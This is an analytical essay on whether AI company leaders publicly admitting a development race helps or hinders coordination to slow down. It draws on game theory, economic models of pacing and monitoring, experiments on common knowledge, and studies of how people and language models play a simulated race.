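# Does Publicly Admitting an AI Race Make Coordination Easier or Harder?

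## What counts as admitting a race?

In an AI race, each developer of artificial intelligence (AI) goes faster than it would choose to if its rivals were slower, and gives up some safety to do so. A developer holds back when it develops AI more slowly or more carefully than the race rewards. Rivals coordinate when they hold back together, whether by agreement, by law or by matching one another's conduct.

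During 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said openly that they were in a race and asked for help slowing it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of one another on 30 November. A similar round of appeals eleven weeks earlier had produced no new laws. It is unclear whether openly admitting a race helps. It might let rivals discover that they all want to slow down, but it might also give each of them a reason to carry on, or warn them that the others mean to win.

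People use the word "race" to argue for opposite things. In a January 2026 memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Their joint text described "intense competitive pressure", but Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, used the word "race" in a personal comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Hegseth was writing about military AI and Gao about AI that builds better AI, so they were not describing quite the same race. Still, both started from the existence of a race, and Hegseth concluded that his side should speed up while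 Gao concluded that everyone should slow down.

### Four kinds of statement

A diagnosis is a public statement that a race exists and does harm, without any promise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when he warned that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can worsen the risks of AI.

An offer goes further, because the speaker commits to holding back if others do. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined in. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. This is a weak offer, because advocating a pause is less than promising one, and the condition that every company and country join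 in may never be met.

An excuse is a public statement that the speaker must race because others do. The term does not imply bad faith, since an excuse can be true. Amodei made one at the same Davos meeting when he said that his side could not simply slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" (transcript of the podcast The AI Daily Brief). By September he had a more exact version. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies could slow down by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), but that if they slowed by more, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead".

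Finally, a vow to win is a public statement that there is a race and that the speaker intends to come first. Hegseth's memorandum is one, and so is the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's line "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

The four labels apply to individual statements better than to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the same paragraph, he asked for AI to slow down enough to be steered safely. A competitor in San Francisco could read that paragraph as an invitation to slow down together, while one in Beijing could read it as a commitment to stay ahead.

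Some uses of the word "race" are not admissions of one. Amodei's "race to the top" is a competition among companies to behave most responsibly, and he says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, reject the metaphor altogether. They argue that a race has a finish line and competition in AI does not, because rivals soon copy what the leader discovers. This is a serious argument against vowing to win, since there may be nothing lasting to win. It is a much weaker argument against diagnosing a race, because companies can push one another to go faster than any of them would like even without a finish line.

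### One table, three games

Whether any of these statements changes a rival's conduct depends on what the rival stands to gain and lose. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents those gains and losses as numbers called payoffs. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) present the following table for two countries that must each choose between an aggressive act, such as building new weapons, and a peaceful one. It applies equally well to two AI developers. Each cell gives the payoff to the developer whose choice is on the left, and the same table gives the rival's payoffs when the rival's choice is on the left.

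| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −d |
| Race | m − c | −c |

Here c is the cost of racing, which for an AI developer includes the risk of accidents from hurrying. A developer incurs it whatever its rival does. The gain from racing while the rival holds back is m, which includes customers, prestige and perhaps military advantage. The damage to a developer that holds back while its rival races is d. The table is a simplification, because real developers have several rivals, can choose from a range of speeds, and choose again every few months.

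If its rival holds back, a developer gets m − c by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is better when m is larger than c. If its rival races, the developer gets −c by racing and −d by holding back, so racing is better when d is larger than c. Different values of m, c and d produce three well-known games.

| Game | m | d | c | Race alone | Both race | Fall behind | Best reply if rival holds back | Best reply if rival races |
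|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −10 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −4 | −10 | Hold back | Race |
| Chicken | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −4 | −2 | Race | Hold back |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if its rival races. Both developers therefore race and get −1 each, although both would get 0 if they held back. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing course alone. Mutual racing fits this definition, but mutual restraint does not, because either developer could go from 0 to 1 by racing.

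The stag hunt differs only in the cost of racing, which rises from 1 to 4. A developer that races alone now loses 2, so it would rather hold back if its rival does. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria. In the first, both developers hold back and get 0, and in the second, both race and get −4. Both prefer the first, but once they are in the second, neither can do better by holding back alone.

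Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other until one of them swerves. Each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. In both stable outcomes, one developer races and gets 6 while the other gives way and gets −2, so they disagree about who should give way. Baliga and Sjöström exclude chicken from their basic model by assuming that d is larger than m, reasoning that conflict destroys value. Chicken requires m to be larger than d, so that the prize for racing alone outweighs the damage of falling behind.

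### Committed and conditional racers

A committed racer prefers to race whatever the rival does, like both players in the prisoner's dilemma above. A conditional racer prefers to hold back if the rival does and to race if the rival races, like both players in the stag hunt. With d at 10, they differ only in whether c is larger than m, and two companies in the same market may well judge that differently. An outsider will have trouble telling them apart, because if a committed racer with a c of 1 faces a conditional racer with a c of 4, both race.

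A conditional racer therefore has to guess what its rival will do. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival races. Holding back then pays −dp on average, because the damage comes only if the rival races. Racing pays m(1 − p) − c, because the gain comes only if the rival holds back while the cost is certain. Racing is the better choice when

m(1 − p) − c > −dp, or, rearranged, p > (c − m) / (d − m).

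With the stag hunt's numbers, the threshold is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 25%. A developer that sincerely prefers mutual restraint will still race if it thinks its rival is 30% likely to race. The threshold is this low because falling behind is so much worse than racing. If d, the loss from falling behind, doubles to 20, the threshold drops to 11%. If c, the loss from racing, doubles to 8 instead, the threshold rises to 75%. So persuading a developer that hurrying is dangerous makes it more willing to hold back when it doubts its rivals, while persuading it that second place would be a catastrophe makes it less willing.

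Even a modest share of committed racers can lead everyone else to race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player knows its own cost of racing but not its rival's. Suppose m is 2, d is 10, and a rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. One rival in four then has a cost below 2 and is a committed racer. A 25% chance of facing one is enough to make every developer with a cost below 4 race too. Half of all developers are now racing, and a 50% chance of facing a racer is enough to make those with a cost below 6 join, which in turn draws in the rest. Everyone races, although three developers in four would have held back if they could have trusted their rival to do the same. In the model, the spiral stops before everyone races only if some players have a cost above d and so hold back whatever their rival does.

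So racing is poor evidence of wanting to race. In September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quoted, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour large firms. A committed racer would refuse the dare, but so would a conditional racer that put the chance of its rivals racing above its threshold, so Sacks could have learned much only if the companies had accepted.

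Journalists tend to call the AI contest a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the label because a company that slows down alone risks defeat, and Transformer used it because each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. Both descriptions fit the stag hunt just as well, since a developer that holds back alone loses 10 in either game. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals would hold back. Hassabis answered roughly that question at Davos, and if he meant what he said, he is a conditional racer.

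### What talk can do in each game

It is hard to establish whether he meant it, because a remark on a conference stage is close to cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody, and can't be checked. Even from an honest speaker, the four kinds of statement would reveal different amounts. A diagnosis amounts to the claim that both sides do worse by racing than by holding back. That is true in all three games, so a committed racer can say it sincerely. An excuse amounts to the claim that d is larger than c, which is true of both committed and conditional racers. Only an offer includes the claim that c is larger than m, which is what a wary rival needs to know. A vow to win is a claim that the speaker will race regardless.

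In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an offer to hold back achieves little even if the rival believes it, because the rival still does better by racing. Talking helps only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as a law. A penalty for racing adds to c. With the numbers above, a penalty larger than 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and one larger than 9 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. Amodei proposed this kind of change in November. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, in a line VandeHei and Allen highlighted.

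Talk matters far more in a stag hunt, since a statement that lowers a rival's estimate from 30% to 20% reverses its choice. Two conditional racers may each prefer restraint and race anyway because neither knows that the other does too. They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. But, as Baliga and Sjöström point out, every player wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. A committed racer with a cost of 1 therefore has good reason to make a false offer of restraint, since it gets 1 instead of −1 if its rival believes the offer.

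In chicken, a developer benefits from the opposite kind of talk. With the numbers above, each developer races unless it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to race, so a developer can get its rival to hold back by convincing the rival that it will race regardless. A vow to win therefore helps the developer whether or not it is true, while an honest offer to hold back invites the rival to race and take the payoff of 6. In a stag hunt, the same vow leads a conditional racer to race, because it raises the racer's estimate of the chance that its rival will race above 25%.

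## Is the AI race the kind of contest that talk could change?

An announcement can help rivals hold back together only if they would keep holding back once they had started. In the simple games above, each developer chooses once, but real developers keep choosing and can speed up again when they see a rival doing so. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms that can watch each other would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

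### A race against a safety threshold

In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold.

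Until a disaster occurs, a firm earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms race until they reach the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader either waits for it or runs ahead, whichever is better for the leader.

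Racing takes the firms further and further above the threshold, so the hazard may keep changing. To handle this, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing forever, from the threshold, worth exactly as much as it is worth under the true hazard. For two tied firms at the threshold, with current profits as the unit:

- pacing forever is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β))
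- racing forever is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

Racing makes profits grow at α − β instead of g(α − β), but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The model also has a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, for a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. When that leader slows from 1 to g, its rival does not, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. It still slows down if the hazard it avoids is larger than that.

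| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants an agreement, even though the public might. Above the upper cutoff, a leader slows down without assurance from its rival. Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

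### What a believable promise could change

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is in the middle region. It uses the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Both firms would rather pace together, which is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5), or 0.400, than race together, which is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345.

Now suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader races, it gets 0.345. If it slows until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.340. If the rival slows down too, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. Slowing down is therefore the better bet if the leader thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to slow down too.

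A public statement could matter in this region. An offer that raised the leader's estimate from 10% to 25% would change its choice, even though no one's payoffs had changed. This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms observe each other but send no messages. In the other two regions, the same offer would not change the leader's choice.

Talk could also come too late. When capabilities are far above the threshold, even firms following the pacing profile keep racing, because a pause would leave them exposed to disaster until safety caught up. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, tied firms give up on pausing once they are about 0.06 above it. Racing takes them that far in an eighth of a unit of time. Faster safety research makes firms more willing to slow down. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a leader facing a hazard of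 0.9 slows down whatever its rival does.

Nobody has measured these quantities for the real AI industry. The best evidence that it belongs in the middle region is what its leaders say. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), begins with Hassabis's conditional support at Davos for a pause and Amodei's reply to the same idea: "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh read these remarks as suggesting that each firm would slow down, but only if its rivals did. This evidence is weak because such remarks are close to cheap talk.

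### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Pacing can last in the example only because each firm can respond to the other. Suppose instead that each had to choose a speed once and keep it forever. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the payoffs to the firm on the left would be:

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pace forever | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Race forever | 0.42 | 0.34 |

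Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When firms can respond to each other, a firm that starts racing soon faces a rival that is racing too, and ends up with about 0.34 instead of 0.42. The threat of that response is a weaker deterrent if the rival takes a long time to notice.

AI companies often use models internally that outsiders have not seen. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't observe the capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and keep the lead it has built. In the middle region, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained only when the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that sustains pacing is about 0.61 units of time, by which point a secret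 racer's extra capability would earn it 84% more than pacing would have. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work inside the company. A chief executive's admission that there is a race does not shorten the lag before rivals learn of that progress.

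But better information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which stopping is permanent, news of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm fears its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first, and two firms that are both capable of stopping are unlikely to race forever.

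Faster news can move firms from intermediate trust back to low trust. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival can stop at all. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they can't, because the wait for proof that the rival has stopped is now short enough to be worthwhile. One firm will stop first and count on the other to follow only if news takes less than 0.56 units. This problem is relevant to offers such as "we will stop if they do", because moderately good monitoring gives each side a reason to let the other go first.

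### Admitting a race and revealing one's place in it

A much older model seems to imply that openness is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that teams racing to build the first powerful AI generally take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

Each team in that model draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A larger μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. All the teams have the same level of enmity towards one another, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas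 give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough of a lead to discourage the team in second place. It can be careful if it is far ahead, but it cuts safety heavily if the two are close. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The last column of the table is an exception, because with low enmity and little reward for skill, making everyone's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

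Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that such exceptions are common. In their model of states racing for a dangerous military technology, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close compete harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain in a summary that a state can also race because it wrongly believes it is behind, and that public information prevents this. Which of the two opposing effects is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Their working paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score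 always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible.

None of this is an argument against admitting that a race exists. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team already knows that it is in a race, how many rivals it has and how hostile they are, even when it doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. The danger comes from learning who is ahead and by how much. A company can say "we are all going too fast" without revealing either.

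In practice, statements about the AI race often do both. Amodei's excuse at Davos, that adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace", implies that the race is close. In a highly decisive race, that is the most dangerous thing for rivals to believe. His later argument, that American companies could slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, makes the size of the lead the central question.

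Capability information looks harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model and useful in Fudenberg and Koh's, largely because teams in the older model choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to check whether a rival is keeping its word. Firms in the newer model can, which keeps them pacing. An evaluator's report on a company's internal models would have both effects, since it would show rivals that the company had slowed down and how close they were to overtaking it. A report that confirmed only whether the company had stayed within an agreed limit would avoid some of the harm.

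### How people and language models play the race

These models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by having 338 participants play in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a company that won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this rose with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

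At the higher risks, two companies would do much better if both played safe. Over nine rounds, two that always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two that always chose Unsafe would average 27 if the maximum risk was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. But each company also had a clear temptation to choose Unsafe, because a single Unsafe round was enough to take the whole prize from a rival that always chose Safe.

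Participants chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. The preregistered main test found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did predict them. When the two companies were level and the participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was less robust and depended on their own previous move.

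Conditional racers would behave this way, but the evidence has limits. The patterns are correlations, and the researchers looked for them only after their registered predictions had failed. The risk also fell on the company that took it, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits both. Most importantly, players could only choose Safe or Unsafe and had no way to make promises. The experiment suggests that people respond to what a rival does, but it didn't test whether they would respond to a rival's promises.

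*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three Google Gemini models. Each model's play also varied less than people's. The paper sorted all the games into eleven common patterns. People's games fell into every pattern, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two.

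These rates are not a reliable forecast of how AI systems would advise a company in a real race. In a separate check on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, changing the story around the game, but not its rules, shifted the share of Unsafe choices by as much as 34 percentage points. An apparent response to a rival's promise could therefore be a response to how the experimenter worded it.

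### More players, governments and disagreement about risk

AI development involves more than two firms. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make matters worse. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 42% to 67% when everybody knows everyone's. Talk also becomes harder, because an offer that depends on every rival's agreement fails if one refuses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Few of those could compete at the frontier today, so an agreement might involve far fewer parties, though still more than two.

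Governments care about more than what a table of company profits can capture. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models countries that must either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the advantage of winning from none to total. When the advantage is large, the loser faces subordination to the winner. Many supporters of racing think this threat makes the contest between countries a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this. They argue that racing is riskier and less rewarding than its supporters assume, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, countries have more room to reassure each other than a prisoner's dilemma implies.

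Role-playing exercises give a rough idea of what happens when companies and governments can talk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the recollections of three people who ran 43 sessions of a game in which participants play states and AI companies. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it, and deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. These are impressions from a game designed partly to raise awareness of AI risk, so they can't show how often real agreements would fail, but they illustrate why a rival might discount a public offer to cooperate.

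The models also assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may decide the outcome for all. Suppose one firm in the worked example puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.4. By the rival's estimate, racing together is worth 0.417 and pacing together is worth 0.400, so it would turn down an offer to pace even if it fully believed the offer. Evidence that the hazard was above 0.5 might change its mind, so a diagnosis that came with such evidence could persuade the rival when an offer alone could not.

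## If everyone already knows there is a race, what does saying so add?

A public admission can change what the people who run AI companies do, even though they already know they are racing, because acting together depends on what people know about each other's knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of residents who each see an act of vandalism through a gap in their curtains, but don't know that their neighbours saw it too. They have mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. If one of them shouts about the vandalism from a window, it becomes common knowledge, and they can go down to the courtyard together.

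The philosopher David Lewis used this idea in 1969 to explain conventions such as driving on the right, which work because drivers expect one another to follow them. The economist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in 1976. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public rituals create common knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues, citing Chwe, explain that advertising can do the same. When a company prominently advertises a new technical standard, viewers learn that other viewers have heard of it too, which matters because a standard is worth adopting only if others adopt it.

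### Why private confirmation can fail

Two chief executives could try to get the same result by emailing each other. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that any finite number of confirmations can leave two players unable to coordinate. His players have to act together without both being told which of two games they are in. The version below keeps his structure but uses the payoffs given earlier for AI developers.

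Suppose two labs are developing AI that is equally likely to be fairly safe or dangerous. Racing carries a payoff penalty of 1 if AI is fairly safe, which puts the labs in a prisoner's dilemma, and 4 if it is dangerous, which puts them in a stag hunt. Only Lab One finds out which is true. If AI is dangerous, Lab One's computer automatically emails Lab Two's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's emails until one goes missing. Each email has a 10% chance of going missing.

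1. If Lab One finds that AI is fairly safe, it races, because racing is better whatever Lab Two does.
2. If Lab Two receives nothing, there is a 91% chance that AI is fairly safe and Lab One is racing. Lab Two races too.
3. Suppose Lab One finds danger but gets no confirmation. Either its email went missing (a 10% chance) or Lab Two's confirmation did (9%). So there is a 53% chance that Lab Two received nothing and is racing. That is above the stag hunt's 25% threshold, so Lab One races.
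4. Suppose Lab Two receives the first email, confirms it and hears nothing more. There is a 53% chance that its confirmation went missing, which would put Lab One in the position described in step 3. Lab Two therefore races.

The same reasoning applies after ten emails or a thousand. By then both labs know about the danger, both know that both know, and so on for many levels, but they still race. More reliable email doesn't help, because the chance in steps 3 and 4 never falls below 50%. A public announcement that both labs hear together gives them common knowledge that they are in a stag hunt, so holding back together becomes an equilibrium. Racing together is still an equilibrium too, so the announcement makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

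The result also depends on the size of the loss from racing. If racing in the dangerous case means a loss of 8 instead of 4, the threshold is 75%, so a 53% chance is below it and a single email can be enough.

AI has more than two developers, and *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the email game, found that the problem can persist when several players meet openly but never all together. But coordination doesn't require perfect common knowledge. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, describes a weaker standard called common p-belief, in which everyone thinks a fact has at least probability p of being true, everyone thinks there is at least probability p that everyone else thinks so, and so on. When p is close to 100%, people can coordinate almost as well as with common knowledge. A widely reported speech can therefore help developers coordinate even if a few of them might have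 missed it.

### How people respond to public news

Real people don't follow Rubinstein's chain of reasoning to its end. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested how much common knowledge matters to people. The study included four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

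Participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs. This is a stag hunt. The researchers varied what each player knew about the price of hot dogs, which determined whether working together was worthwhile:

- With private knowledge, a player knew the price but not whether the partner knew it.
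- With shared knowledge, a messenger had told both players, and one or both knew something about what the other had heard.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Kyle Thomas told the Harvard Gazette in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of players tried to work together when they had private knowledge, 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

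So saying aloud what both sides already know can make a large difference, even though half the players took the risk without it. But the players had an easier problem than AI developers do. Once they knew that the price was high, they had no reason to suspect that their partner preferred to work alone, whereas a developer has to worry that its rival is committed to racing.

Steven Pinker, one of the researchers, has since studied how people recognise common knowledge. In 2026 De Freitas and colleagues showed 57 people animations of two security guards noticing spilled coffee. After each one, participants judged whether a very long chain of beliefs ("Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes...") was justified. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% said it was justified. When each guard had seen it from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5% still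 said so. People can therefore believe that something is common knowledge when it isn't. An executive who has told a few rivals that he wants to slow down might wrongly assume that the whole industry knows.

Blunt speech creates common knowledge more reliably than hints do. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which Pinker and James Lee asked people to read about bribes, threats and sexual overtures. When a character only hinted, readers became less sure with each added level of "he knows that she knows", but when the character spoke plainly, they stayed certain at every level. Many statements about the AI race are closer to hints. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast quoted by Axios, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." A rival could take this as support for a slowdown without being sure that other rivals had taken it the same way.

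### Which fact becomes common knowledge

In the butcher and baker game, players heard over a loudspeaker that working together would benefit them. An announcement that everyone is racing could instead discourage cooperation. If developers take it as a forecast, even those who would race only if others did will race.

Common knowledge that most developers would stop if others did can encourage restraint, but only if "most" means a large majority. With one rival, the 25% threshold means conditional racers can hold back only if fewer than a quarter of developers are committed racers. If the true share is higher, announcing it won't help. With four rivals, each would have to be about 93% likely to hold back, independently of the others, to give a 75% chance that none raced.

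People who hear "we are all racing and it is dangerous" may conclude from the danger that others want to stop, or from the racing that others will continue. They are less likely to draw the second conclusion from an offer to stop if others do.

Rivals may also give a public statement more weight than the evidence behind it deserves. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to estimate something correctly but also want to match what others do. Each person has some private evidence and hears one public signal. In equilibrium, the weight each person gives to the public signal is

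α / (α + β(1 − r)),

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private evidence, and r is the importance of matching others. If r is 0, the formula gives the weight that the public signal deserves as evidence.

Suppose AI developers each want to choose the right speed on a scale from 0 to 100, but also want to stay close to the speeds the others choose. One developer's own research points to 40, while a public claim points to 80. The research is three times as precise as the claim.

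| Importance of matching others (r) | Weight on the public claim | Speed chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 56 |
| 0.9 | 77% | 71 |

The developers in the model are all rational. Each moves towards the public claim because it expects the others to do so. If the claim is wrong, they all go wrong in the same direction. A badly informed boast that someone is about to win could speed up the whole industry, and a badly informed alarm could slow it down.

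Morris and Shin warned that public information can therefore do more harm than good. Their formulas imply that a public signal is worse than silence only if it is less precise than the private evidence and r is above 0.5. When r is 0.9, for example, the signal does harm if it is less than 80% as precise as the private evidence. The seriousness of this risk is disputed, and one reply is subtitled "Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con". The warning also fits AI imperfectly, because matching others brings no benefit to the group as a whole in the model, whereas AI developers can all gain by holding back together.

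### Staff who hide what they think

Besides not knowing what others know, people may misjudge what others want, because people hide their views. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. The government then looks secure until some minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger. That encourages a few more people to speak, which makes the opposition seem larger still.

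Small differences can decide whether a statement starts a cascade. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes models in which each person acts once a certain number of others have. Imagine ten engineers at an AI company who all privately want to slow down. The first will say so regardless, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second engineer also waits for two colleagues, only the first ever speaks. An outsider would see unanimous concern in one case and a lone dissenter in the other, although the engineers' opinions are the same in both. Nobody can see in advance how many colleagues each person is waiting for, so it is hard to predict which statement will start a cascade.

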